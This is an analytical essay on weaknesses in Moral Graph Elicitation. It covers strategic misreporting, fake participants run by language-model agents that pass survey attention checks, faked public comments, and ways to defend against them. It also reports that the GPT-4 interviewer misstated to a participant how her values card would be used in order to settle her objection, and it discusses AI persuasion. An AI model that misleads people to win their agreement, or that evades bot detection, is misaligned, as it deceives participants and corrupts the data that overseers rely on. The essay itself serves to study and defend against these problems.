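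In the simpler graph, only X and Y can win, and with two options a procedure can make answering truthfully the best choice. If the operator had asked which card she wanted and decided by majority, she could have done as well as possible by telling the truth. She has a reason to lie only because the operator asked which card was wiser. That wording suits people who want the wiser value to win, but it gives anyone else a new reason to misreport.

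Defenders can reply that such people should be rare. A participant who believes that Y is wiser and still wants X at the top would have a chatbot follow a value that, by MGE's definition of wisdom, she thinks people outgrow. In the trial, participants saw their card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and about 89% said their card had ended up in a fair position. This suggests that most people whose value lost did not resent it, although the result had no consequences. Moreover, the definition of wisdom concerns how a person would choose for herself, while this participant cares about what a stranger will do after reading the chatbot's answer.

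### What she would have to know

To be sure of gaining from a strategic answer, the participant would need to know how the others had voted and which other links existed. The process Klingefjord and colleagues describe shows her three stories to judge but no running tally of votes. Vlek lists ignorance as one reason people do not manipulate procedures that they could in theory manipulate, and MGE participants know fairly little about the other votes and links.

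But some lies need little knowledge. If X has no links to other cards and is not part of a loop, blocking its link to Y cannot push X down the ranking. Someone who cares only about getting X to the top can therefore vote against every story in which a person gives up X, and will usually do at least as well as by voting honestly. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves a related result for ranked ballots with three options. If a rule is far from being a dictatorship and from allowing only two outcomes, a random false ballot gets a randomly chosen voter a better outcome with non-negligible probability. MGE doesn't use ranked ballots, and the probability may still be small, but the result is a reason not to rely on voters' ignorance alone to prevent manipulation.

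Keeping participants ignorant of how the cards rank is also hard to combine with MGE's aim of being auditable. The team put the 2023 graph online so that anyone could explore it. If the operator repeated the process to update the graph, participants could look up which cards were close to the top and plan their votes accordingly. The operator could hide the graph until voting closed, but it would eventually have to publish the result, and the next round's participants could read it.

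### How often one vote decides

In a large election, a single vote almost never matters, so voters have little reason to vote strategically. MGE divides its votes over many pairs, so each vote is more likely to decide a result. Suppose fifteen people judge a pair, roughly the most the 2023 trial could have averaged per link. If each of the other fourteen is equally likely to say yes or no, they split evenly about 21% of the time, and the fifteenth person decides the result. If each has a 70% chance of saying yes, this happens about 6% of the time. In a yes-or-no vote among 500 people, the corresponding chances are about 4% and practically zero.

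A participant who judges three evenly contested pairs would have about a 50% chance of deciding at least one of them. But each decisive vote settles only one link, and most links do not determine which card ranks first. The chance of deciding the winner is therefore smaller and depends on the shape of the graph.

More participants would make each vote less decisive only if the number of votes grew faster than the number of pairs. But new participants also bring new cards, which create new pairs. An operator could limit the number of pairs and collect a hundred or more votes on each, though this would leave many possible links untested.

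### The effort of a false card

The designers' argument that values are hard to fabricate applies to the interview but not to the wisdom vote. The participant in the example can give an honest interview and then misreport her vote with one click. Answering "not sure" is enough to prevent a yes majority, and she doesn't have to claim that the person in the story failed to become wiser. Her answer leaves seven yes votes out of fifteen, or out of fourteen if the operator excludes her.

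Defenders can argue more convincingly that the cards themselves resist manipulation, because a card's score comes from the links that point to it. Fifty people describing the same value give it no more weight than one person would, and a false card gets no score until other participants judge it wiser than something else. In a vote on statements, by contrast, every false vote of support adds directly to the total.

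But a false card can give its author more influence over the links. The software picks the three stories closest in meaning to the participant's card. Someone who wants to vote on moves away from "Religious Adherence" could describe a similar value in the interview, and the software would then probably show her stories about those moves. She would need about 15 minutes and some plausible answers.

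### Do people lie when they could?

Economists have studied lying in experiments where participants, for example, roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report. Researchers cannot tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare the reports with what honest rolls would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 such studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the payoffs 500-fold changed this share little. From further experiments, the researchers concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

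This is encouraging for MGE, but both motives are probably weaker in a wisdom vote. Someone who reports the best-paying number may worry about looking like a cheat, while a "no" on a story about religious faith arouses no suspicion. Whether an invented person became wiser is a matter of judgement, unlike the number on a die, so a participant who wants the answer to be no can easily talk herself into it without feeling that she is lying. The die experiments also test lies that benefit the liar, whereas an opponent of abortion who votes falsely may think that she is saving a life.

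Real elections give evidence about people who care about the result. Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated from Japanese general-election data that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of these voted for a candidate other than the one they most preferred. *Strategic Votes and Sincere Counterfactuals* puts strategic voting in Spain at about 2.19%, based on a post-election survey.

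Defenders can cite the small share of votes that went to someone other than the voter's favourite, even with a government at stake. Critics can reply that a large share of voters were strategic, and that most people are willing to vote tactically but seldom have reason to, because a strategic voter whose favourite can win votes for the favourite. The critics' reading matters more for MGE, since the process might give people reason to misreport more often than an election does. How often would depend on how many participants want one value to win while believing that another is wiser, and nobody has measured that number.

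Lying at the rates found in Japan and Spain would do little harm to links with many votes and modest harm to links with few. If 60% of participants believe Y is wiser than X and fifteen people vote on the pair, the link forms about 79% of the time when everyone is honest. It forms about 74% of the time if 3% of the people who believe Y is wiser say no, and about 62% if 10% of them do. With hundreds of votes, the link would almost always form unless more than a sixth of those people lied.

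### Low stakes in 2023

The 2023 trial had no consequences, so critics can accept all of this and still doubt that it tells us much about a process that does. The 500-fold increase in payoffs is the best evidence that larger stakes need not produce more lying, but those stakes were financial. Stakes also affect who takes part, and a public process that set ChatGPT's answers on abortion would attract people with strong views about the right outcome.

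Defenders could answer part of this doubt with a modest experiment. The operator would assign each participant a card at random and promise half of them a small bonus if their card ranked first. Everyone would then vote on stories in which somebody gives up the participant's assigned card for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in "no" votes from 50% to 60%, the experiment would need about 390 votes in each group, or roughly 130 people casting three votes each. A bonus is a poor substitute for a moral conviction, so a small effect would not reassure everyone, but a large one would show that people misreport their judgements of wisdom even for a little money.

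## Fake participants and machine-written life stories

A participant who votes against her own judgement still has only one interview and three wisdom votes, while a Sybil attacker gets another interview and three more votes with each fake account. The interview would slow down an attacker who had to write every conversation by hand, but it is a much smaller obstacle to one who uses a language model to play the participants.

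### What an invented life used to cost

Suppose a campaign wants fifty fake participants to defend "Religious Adherence" in the abortion scenario. Voting "no" on a story takes a second, but each participant must first complete an interview, so the campaign needs fifty different personal histories. Each participant's answers must also be consistent. A woman who has said she has no children cannot later describe advising her daughter. If the campaign reused its best history, anyone reading the transcripts might notice. When people wrote these histories themselves, each extra fake therefore took about as much work as the last, and probably more once the writers had used up their own experiences.

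If the designers are right about lived values, a value should be even harder to fake for someone who has never lived by it, because that person knows little about what it leads people to notice. A language model can supply details that a hired writer would miss, because it has learned from a huge amount of text in which people describe their faith, their children and their regrets. MGE depends on this ability, since GPT-4 writes the transition stories. If those stories are believable enough for participants to judge, a model could tell the interviewer a similar story in the first person.

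Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, make the same point about market research. An AI agent can discuss a shampoo coherently and at length without ever having used it, and they argue that nobody can tell this from its answers. The argument about lived experience may therefore be right about people and still fail as a defence for MGE, because a card from a fake participant could list the same attentional policies as a card from a real one, even though it doesn't describe anyone's life.

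### Westwood's synthetic respondent

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that completes surveys on its own. One part reads each page, including pictures and video, and enters the answers with simulated mouse movements, reading pauses and typing errors. The other part is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests, which receives a randomly drawn persona with an age, education, income, home state and party, and keeps a record of its earlier answers. A single prompt of about 500 words instructed the model to answer as a person would, but gave no guidance on individual questions.

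Westwood ran each main test 300 times, each with a new persona. On 20 standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots, the agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

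The personas' life details were also consistent. Those aged 35 to 44 reported about two children and four hours a week at children's sporting events. One 88-year-old had three children but spent no time at such events because the children had grown up. An interviewer trying to catch a fake would look for inconsistencies in such details, but MGE's chatbot does not screen for fakes.

When Westwood told the agent to favour the Republican party, the share of personas who preferred the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38.3% to 97.3%, while their stated party membership hardly changed. He also examined seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, and found that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led.

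The experiment used mostly fixed-option questions and short written answers, not a long interview. MGE's follow-up questions depend on the participant's previous answer, which gives a fake participant more chances to contradict itself, but a model with a record of its earlier answers should handle this well. Nobody appears to have run such an agent through MGE, though the test would be useful and inexpensive.

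In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) raise a stronger objection to what Westwood's agent proves about real panels. They argue that completing a survey is much easier than getting an account on a well-run platform, building a credible history there and staying undetected. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so others cannot check his results. PNAS, which published Westwood's study, rejected their letter. One of them works for Prolific, which supplied MGE's participants, and another used to advise it. They are still right to distinguish completing a survey from keeping a credible account, and this shifts attention from the interview to the accounts.

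### How many fakes are already in the panels

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested for AI agents among respondents on seven platforms. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to learn how often real humans fail. Five tests worked well, including typing speed and rhythm, instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read, and questions that few humans can answer. Every commercial agent that ran on simple instructions failed at least one of the five, compared with only 2.4% of the people tested in person. On Prolific, 6.0% of respondents failed at least one, not significantly more than in person. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small paid tasks, 41.0% failed at least one.

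Staff at Prolific and their colleagues found less evidence of chatbots. *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that their tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggested scripted bots rather than chatbots, since the chatbots the researchers tried did better than humans on nearly every measure. Prolific paid for the study, and Westwood objected that outsiders cannot test the tool.

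Real people who ask a chatbot for help are a separate problem. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the 712,930 submissions they had made since December 2022. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions. At that rate, about five of the 500 participants in the 2023 trial would have had help.

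AI use is probably higher in interviews, because people are more likely to want help with writing than with ticking boxes. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey with several written questions and suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific, against more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, so 45% is an upper limit. The estimate from Sehgal and colleagues could also be too low, since it covers only ChatGPT and most of the workers also used other AI services.

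Prolific's good results are reassuring about a study like the 2023 trial. They are weaker evidence about a process with consequences, because the motive for cheating on Prolific is a small payment. Zhang and colleagues asked one expert, who had full knowledge of their tests, to build an agent. The tests never caught it, although its designer did not try to get past reCAPTCHA, Google's check for bots. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 a run, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to make money.

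A campaign that wants to change what ChatGPT tells pregnant teenagers doesn't need to make money. At $6.23 each, interviewing 50 fake participants would cost about $312, and interviewing 500 would cost about $3,115, a sixteenth of what the Meaning Alignment Institute budgeted for its planned global run. The accounts and the expert's time would cost extra, and the interviews would be one of the cheaper parts of the attack.

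### Fabricated comments in public consultations

Organisations with a stake in a decision already fake public participation on a large scale. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

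About 8.5 million of the fakes came from a campaign that the broadband industry paid for. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), internet providers paid marketing firms more than $4 million to collect comments, and the investigators found no evidence that the providers knew of the fraud. That is about 47 cents or more per fake comment. The firms drew people to their websites with free offers and put their names on comments they had not written. Fakes came from both sides of the dispute. According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, one college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million. The Attorney General recovered $4.4 million from the firms responsible, roughly what the industry had spent.

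In the best-documented recent case with a link to AI, the board of the Los Angeles area's air-quality regulator voted in June 2025 on rules that would have added a fee to gas water heaters and furnaces. The Los Angeles Times found in *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) that more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an item. It rejected the rules seven to five.

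When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed commenters, at least three said they had not written anything. This shows that some comments were fake, but not how many. Wilkins notes in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that it is unclear where the campaign used AI. CiviClick does advertise a generator that varies the wording of messages. The consultant who ran the campaign said that CiviClick made "the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored interview and had reason to exaggerate.

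Fakes are much harder to spot when their wording varies. In another case, more than 12,000 comments to the US Department of Labor supported a plan to open retirement savings to private equity. They followed five templates, identical down to the punctuation, according to a Bloomberg investigation that The Daily Beast summarised in *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People*. A language model could have written 12,000 different letters, but that would not have hidden the fact that some of the supposed supporters had died before they commented. In both this case and the California one, the firmest evidence came from checking the people behind the names.

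Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that US law requires agencies to consider what comments argue, but does not require them to consider how many they receive. Reporters and politicians count them anyway, so the number can still matter. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the government's consultation website could claim that the comment represented up to 999,999 people. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this and raised one count from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

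Fake participants are less of a threat to MGE than to a petition because the software merges matching cards, but the wisdom votes do depend on how many participants vote each way. A Sybil attacker completes the interviews mainly to get access to the votes.

### Five defences

Defences against fake participants fall into two groups. Some control who gets an account, and others try to recognise a machine during the interview.

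| Defence | Effect on fake accounts | Effect on real people who let a chatbot answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited random sample | Stops nearly all of them | None | Shuts out everyone the operator does not draw |
| Panel vetting | Stops cheap accounts, but not patiently built or bought ones | Some, if the platform tracks workers across studies | Limits the process to one company's members |
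| Identity checks | Stops invented people, but not borrowed or stolen identities | None | Privacy, and exclusion of people without documents |
| Personhood credentials | Limits each person to one account, but people can lend or sell theirs | None | Needs an issuer that everyone trusts |
| Detection during the interview | Catches ordinary agents, but can miss one built to beat the tests | Some, mainly through pasting | Rejects some genuine participants |

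An invited sample limits fake participants because the operator chooses who takes part, so an attacker cannot add participants directly. In an open process with 500 genuine participants, an attacker needs 56 fake accounts to make up 10% of the total. If the operator instead draws 500 accounts at random from a pool, the attacker needs about one fake account for every nine genuine ones in the pool to get the same share on average. Sehgal and colleagues put Prolific's active pool in the United States at 101,954 workers, so the attacker would need more than 11,300 fake accounts.

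This figure overstates how safe Prolific is, because studies there normally accept whichever workers are available instead of drawing names at random, and software is always available. Drawing from a list of postal addresses is much safer, since an attacker cannot easily add homes to it, and Westwood considers polls that use such lists "likely" immune to his attack. But an invited person can still take a bribe, follow a campaign's instructions or hand the interview to a chatbot. A random draw limits these problems only because a campaign cannot know in advance whom the operator will invite.

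Panel vetting relies on an account's history. Rothschild and colleagues list permanent identities, records of behaviour over time, device checks and searches for unusual patterns across surveys. Zhang and colleagues checked the enrolment procedures of platforms with low failure rates and thought they would stop anyone launching many agents at once. But researchers who use panels rarely punish suspicious answers. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 with a recorded payment decision where the instructions had clearly banned AI. An attacker could build up a good record with the same agent and earn some money. Accounts are also for sale. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people trade Mechanical Turk worker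 numbers.

An identity check is only as reliable as the link between the document and the person at the keyboard. The net neutrality campaign used the names of real people, so checking that each name existed would not have caught it. Contacting the named person works better but takes time, and it requires participants to give their names in a conversation that may cover abortion or faith. Personhood credentials are meant to avoid this. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who has no credential yet, and the holder can then prove this to any website without revealing who they are. That would stop one person from running many accounts, unless they could borrow or buy other people's credentials. It would also give the issuer power over who can take part.

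Detecting fake participants during the interview has to rely more on how people type than on what they write. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors easily recognise careless use of AI but do little better than chance against agents that play a whole respondent. Those agents still left traces in their behaviour. An interview helps because the participant has to type several answers, and the operator can analyse the typing in all of them.

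But even good tests make mistakes, and when fakes are rare, most of the people flagged will be real. If five of 500 participants were agents, tests that caught all five but had a 2.4% false alarm rate would also remove about twelve real people. The tests also need to stay secret, because the only agent that always escaped detection in Zhang and colleagues' study was the one whose designer knew the tests. This is a problem for MGE, which is meant to let outsiders audit the process. An operator could publish the interview prompts and keep the detection tests private, but the public would then have to trust the operator about whom it had excluded and why.

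### What a closed process gives up

Open participation without such defences can go wrong very quickly. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an online survey that researchers shared through professional and social networks in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of the responses. Operators of an open process on a more contentious topic, such as abortion advice, should expect worse. An operator who cannot check identities properly is therefore better off with an invited sample.

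The drawback is especially serious for MGE, because its designers want the graph to improve as more people join. Klingefjord and colleagues compare MGE to filling an unusual job by asking everyone in the world to recommend the best person they know. They model the process on Wikipedia, where anyone with relevant knowledge can contribute. They criticise methods that choose experts beforehand because those methods miss expertise that nobody thought to look for. A sample of 500 includes plenty of parents and some women who have considered an abortion, but if one person in a thousand has the experience that matters for a question, there is a 61% chance that the sample contains none of them.

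Closed participation can also make the result less legitimate. Klingefjord and colleagues note that people accept a process more readily when they believe its input came from an appropriate group. Someone who cares about the question but isn't invited may not be convinced that 500 strangers resembled the country. Supporters of invited samples can reply that an open process usually attracts people with spare time and strong opinions, so it may represent the public less well even without fake participants.

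The operator could recover some of what is lost by splitting the process. Anyone could give an interview and submit a card, but only an invited sample would vote on the stories. Fake participants could then put forward values but not promote them. They could still flood the graph, and 2,000 plausible fake cards would leave each pair of genuine cards with very few votes. Merging similar cards would remove some of the fakes, and the operator could cap the number of cards that reach the voters. But a cap would require a way to choose which cards to keep, and attackers would target that method.

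## How the AI interviewer shapes the values card

Even if an operator keeps out every fake participant, the cards may misrepresent the real ones, because a language model conducts the interviews. It chooses the next question, summarizes the last answer, decides what goes on the card and replies when the participant objects. Klingefjord and colleagues list model bias as a limitation only for the transition stories, but the model has at least as much room to influence the result in the interview, where each participant talks to it alone.

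The researchers published one complete interview, with the participant whose card was "Religious Adherence". One interview cannot show how often the model distorts what people say, and this one is unusual because the researchers chose it for its ideological opening message. But it shows in detail how a card can drift from what the participant said, and the researchers present it as a success.

### Choosing the next question

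In her opening message, the participant said that the girl should obey God and that an abortion would harm the baby, who she believed feels pain and has a soul. The chatbot's first reply mentioned both religious teaching and the sacredness of life, and asked for a story about a decision she had based on these values. She answered with the commandment against killing. The chatbot then remarked that her faith strongly influenced her decisions and asked what she paid attention to when she followed it, but it never returned to her concern about the baby.

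This was a reasonable question, but the chatbot could just as reasonably have asked what she notices when she thinks of an unborn baby as having a soul, or when she last protected someone helpless. Her answers might have led to a card about protecting the vulnerable, which would have competed with different cards elsewhere in the graph. So the value she contributed depended partly on the chatbot's second reply.

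Later questions left her less room to answer in her own words. She could answer yes to all four questions in the chatbot's last two messages before the draft. When it asked whether consulting the Bible helped her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, she agreed in almost the same words. Survey designers avoid such questions because many people tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests. The question about confidence was also odd for MGE because it was about what reading the Bible is useful for, and the chatbot should look for what matters beyond usefulness.

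### Summing up the answers

The chatbot began its replies by summarizing what she had said, and some of the summaries changed her meaning. She wrote that during her pregnancy scare she would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. The chatbot replied that she had been torn between her situation and her faith, a conflict she had not mentioned. Later she wrote that she had been scared and worried and had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. The chatbot presented what she regretted not doing as a habit, telling her that when she makes decisions, she pays attention to her fear and worry and reflects on the full outcomes of her actions.

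She corrected neither summary, perhaps because she thought they were close enough. Someone who regrets ignoring an outcome probably does try to consider it now, so the second summary may have been a sensible guess about her. But an attentional policy should come from the participant, not the model. An uncorrected mistake also affects the rest of the interview, because the chatbot bases its next question on its own summary.

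### Drafting the card

The operator uses a separate prompt to turn the interview into a card. A reader can compare each of the four lines on the "Religious Adherence" card with what the participant wrote.

| Line on the card | Closest thing in her messages |
|---|---|
| Situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions | The Bible tells Christians what to do in almost any circumstance |
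| Feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles | Nothing about loyalty or blessing; she mentioned fear, worry and confidence |
| Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs | The girl should do what Jesus would want |
| Consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs | She had not fully considered the outcome of an abortion |

The model also left the baby out of the card, along with the answer in the interview that came closest to an attentional policy in her own words. When the chatbot asked what she attends to in moments of reflection, she said that she thinks of how others would feel and does not just focus on herself.

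The most important change was to the card's scope. The participant had described how she finds guidance for herself and had spoken only of Christianity and the Bible, but the model wrote about "the user" and "their religious beliefs", which covers every religion. The design of MGE is partly responsible, because the interviewer asks people what they attend to in their own choices, and the card then lists what ChatGPT should attend to when it answers somebody else. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a person and for a language model may differ in some contexts.

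### Answering her objection

When the chatbot showed her the card and invited changes, she wrote that it was exactly right as long as the person was a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot could have solved this by replacing "religious" with "Christian" on the card. Instead it told her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users" and that ChatGPT would respect other people's beliefs in line with their own values. It then asked whether she was satisfied with the card as it was.

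She said no, and repeated that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot replied that the process was about how her values might guide ChatGPT's interactions with her specifically, and asked whether the card was accurate for those interactions. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she wrote. The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The card that Klingefjord and colleagues print does not mention that she limited her approval to fellow Christians.

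What the chatbot told her contradicts the graph's purpose. The Meaning Alignment Institute's October report gives the goal as "one fine-tuned model that works for Republicans, for Democrats" and for people across cultures. Klingefjord and colleagues mention personalised models only as a possible answer to conflicts the graph cannot resolve. Otherwise, a developer would look up the top card for the context of a conversation, whoever the user is. If "Religious Adherence" had come top in a context such as "when advising someone in distress", it could have guided ChatGPT's answers to Muslims and Buddhists, an outcome she had twice rejected.

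The mistake did no harm in practice, because the scenario was about a Christian girl and the card lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth" in its part of the graph. But the participant approved the card only after the chatbot had told her something untrue about how developers would use it, so her approval doesn't show that she accepted the intended use. It is also unclear whether she would have been happier with the winning card, which isn't limited to Christians either.

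There is no reason to think anyone planned this. Language models often reassure people who are unhappy with an answer, and GPT-4 may have made up the explanation on the spot. However, a dishonest operator could get the same result by instructing the chatbot to settle objections without changing the draft. A reader who saw only the transcript could not tell which had happened.

Klingefjord and colleagues, by contrast, write that the process found the things she attends to for their own sake, and they call the card "a substantial reduction in ideology". The card is certainly less ideological than her opening message, but a model can reduce ideology either by finding a value beneath the slogan or by leaving out whatever people would argue about. The card contains nothing about murder or the baby's soul, and it drops the limit to Christians, which she defended to the end. In the researchers'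 favour, she thought the rest of the card was exactly right, and obedience to God was in her first message. The interview seems to have found one of her values but separated it from the beliefs that gave it meaning for her.

### What endorsement proves

Klingefjord and colleagues rely heavily on the fact that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. This would be strong evidence if people reliably rejected cards that misdescribed them, but *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) showed that people can miss large changes to their own moral opinions.

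Researchers asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some participants rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight crime. The researchers then asked them to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a slip of paper with some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing altered statements underneath. Two of the three statements now meant the opposite, but the ratings had not changed, so participants appeared to hold the opposite view on those two. As each participant read a statement, the experimenter summed up the new position in a question, much as MGE's chatbot does.

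Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. The undetected reversals shifted ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed about a third of the reversals even when they had chosen the most extreme rating. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness".

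*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used the same method with political statements in Argentina but, unlike earlier work in Sweden, found no change in voting intentions. People were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they had not noticed the alteration. An MGE participant has more to judge by than a mark on a scale, because she has just spent several minutes discussing the subject. The "Religious Adherence" participant did notice that something was wrong. Choice blindness is a reason to doubt the endorsements, but it does not show that most of them are mistaken.

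People may also approve a card because it would fit almost anyone. This is the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept a vague description as an accurate description of oneself. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated it in 1949 by giving his students a personality test and then handing them all the same text as their individual results. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. Values cards are more specific than Forer's text, and Klingefjord and colleagues insist that attentional policies are never vague. But a line such as "situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions" would suit nearly every believer.

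One result from the trial might point to the same problem. The researchers showed participants six cards, some from their own scenario and some from the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations, but the rates would also be similar if the cards were too general to belong to any situation. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, especially since the software had picked cards similar to the participant's own. Participants rejected more than 60% of the cards, so they were not simply approving everything.

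People can also be impressed by a description of their values without finding it accurate. In *AI and My Values*, 20 people texted a chatbot for a month and then judged how well a model had understood their values. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values, but participants also objected when the model relied too heavily on what they happened to say, missed cultural nuance or fell back on archetypes. They had a two-hour interview in which to notice such faults, while the median MGE participant spent 15 minutes on the whole process.

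That model also consistently overestimated how much people cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. A similar bias in MGE's interviewer would matter a great deal in the abortion scenario, where some cards are about following a faith and others, such as "Informed Autonomy", are about deciding for oneself. The trial's transcripts could show whether GPT-4 had this bias in 2023, but nobody appears to have checked.

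### When the conversation changes the participant

A values card can accurately record what someone thinks at the end of an interview even if the interviewer influenced those thoughts. Early experiments on this kind of influence gave people a writing assistant that had an opinion. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes one in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, and reports that those who used such an assistant were more likely to take its side than those who wrote without suggestions. In related experiments, the writers' own attitudes also moved toward the assistant's opinion, and most writers did not notice.

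*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how an assistant can shape what people write even when they don't give in to it. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they chose from. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and its assistant was openly one-sided. The parallel with a values card is still close, because a participant can agree with every line on her card without having decided which of her concerns it should include. The model's wording may also affect how MGE's participants see one another, since they know one another only through text that a model wrote. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how help from AI changes the way readers see writers and their views.

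MGE's interviewer is meant to be neutral, so the most relevant experiment is one with a neutral chatbot. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants filled in a standard values questionnaire. For the second dilemma, 150 participants first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the models to help people reason without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed text summarising the considerations in the dilemma.

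The conversations moved people's priorities towards their own interests and away from their obligations to others. Relative to the readers, their priorities shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, a small to medium effect that came mostly from a greater emphasis on personal success and status. The shift had disappeared by the third dilemma, which involved no chatbot. People's ratings of the chatbot did not predict how much their priorities had shifted, so asking MGE participants whether they liked the interviewer would probably not reveal its influence.

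The effect faded, but that would not help the moral graph, because MGE's software drafts the card during the conversation, when such an effect would be strongest. The effect may be smaller in MGE, because participants in the experiment began by asking the chatbot what was worth weighing, whereas MGE's interviewer mostly asks the participant questions. Some of the shift in the experiment may also have come from extra time spent thinking, since the conversations took several minutes longer than reading the text. On the other hand, people whose general priorities can shift in ten minutes may be even easier to influence on what a chatbot should say in a single situation, which few of them will have considered before.

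A dishonest operator could tell the interviewer to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive models are when given such an instruction. In its first experiments, people discussed a British policy question with either a model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The models raised agreement by about 14 percentage points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions raised it by 8.3 points, even with paid preparation and cash prizes. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this fading would again come too late for a card written on the day of the conversation.

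An interviewer that follows MGE's instructions should be much less persuasive than the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested. They found that the models' advantage over the debaters came mostly from how many factual claims they made, about 37 in a conversation. When the researchers limited the models to short messages at human typing speed, they did no better than debaters who had received coaching. MGE's chatbot writes short messages and mostly asks questions, so a persuasive version would be easy to recognise from its transcripts. Participants might not recognise it, because in the study, people's sense that their partner had lied barely correlated with how many of the partner's claims were false (0.05). In the published MGE interview, the participant kept insisting that her card should apply only to Christians, but she had no way to check the chatbot's claim about how developers would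 use the card.

### One interviewer for everyone

Human interviewers influence answers too, and survey researchers have a standard way to estimate the damage. Let m be the number of people each interviewer talks to, and let ρ be the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. Each interviewer's habits push all m of their answers in the same direction, so these answers contain less information than answers from m separate interviewers would. If σ² is the total variance of the answers and n is the number of participants, the variance of the survey's average is

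(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the factor by which interviewers inflate the variance. With 50 interviews each and ρ = 0.01, meaning that interviewers account for 1% of the variation, it is 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49. A survey of 500 people by ten such interviewers is therefore only as precise as a survey of about 336 people without interviewer effects.

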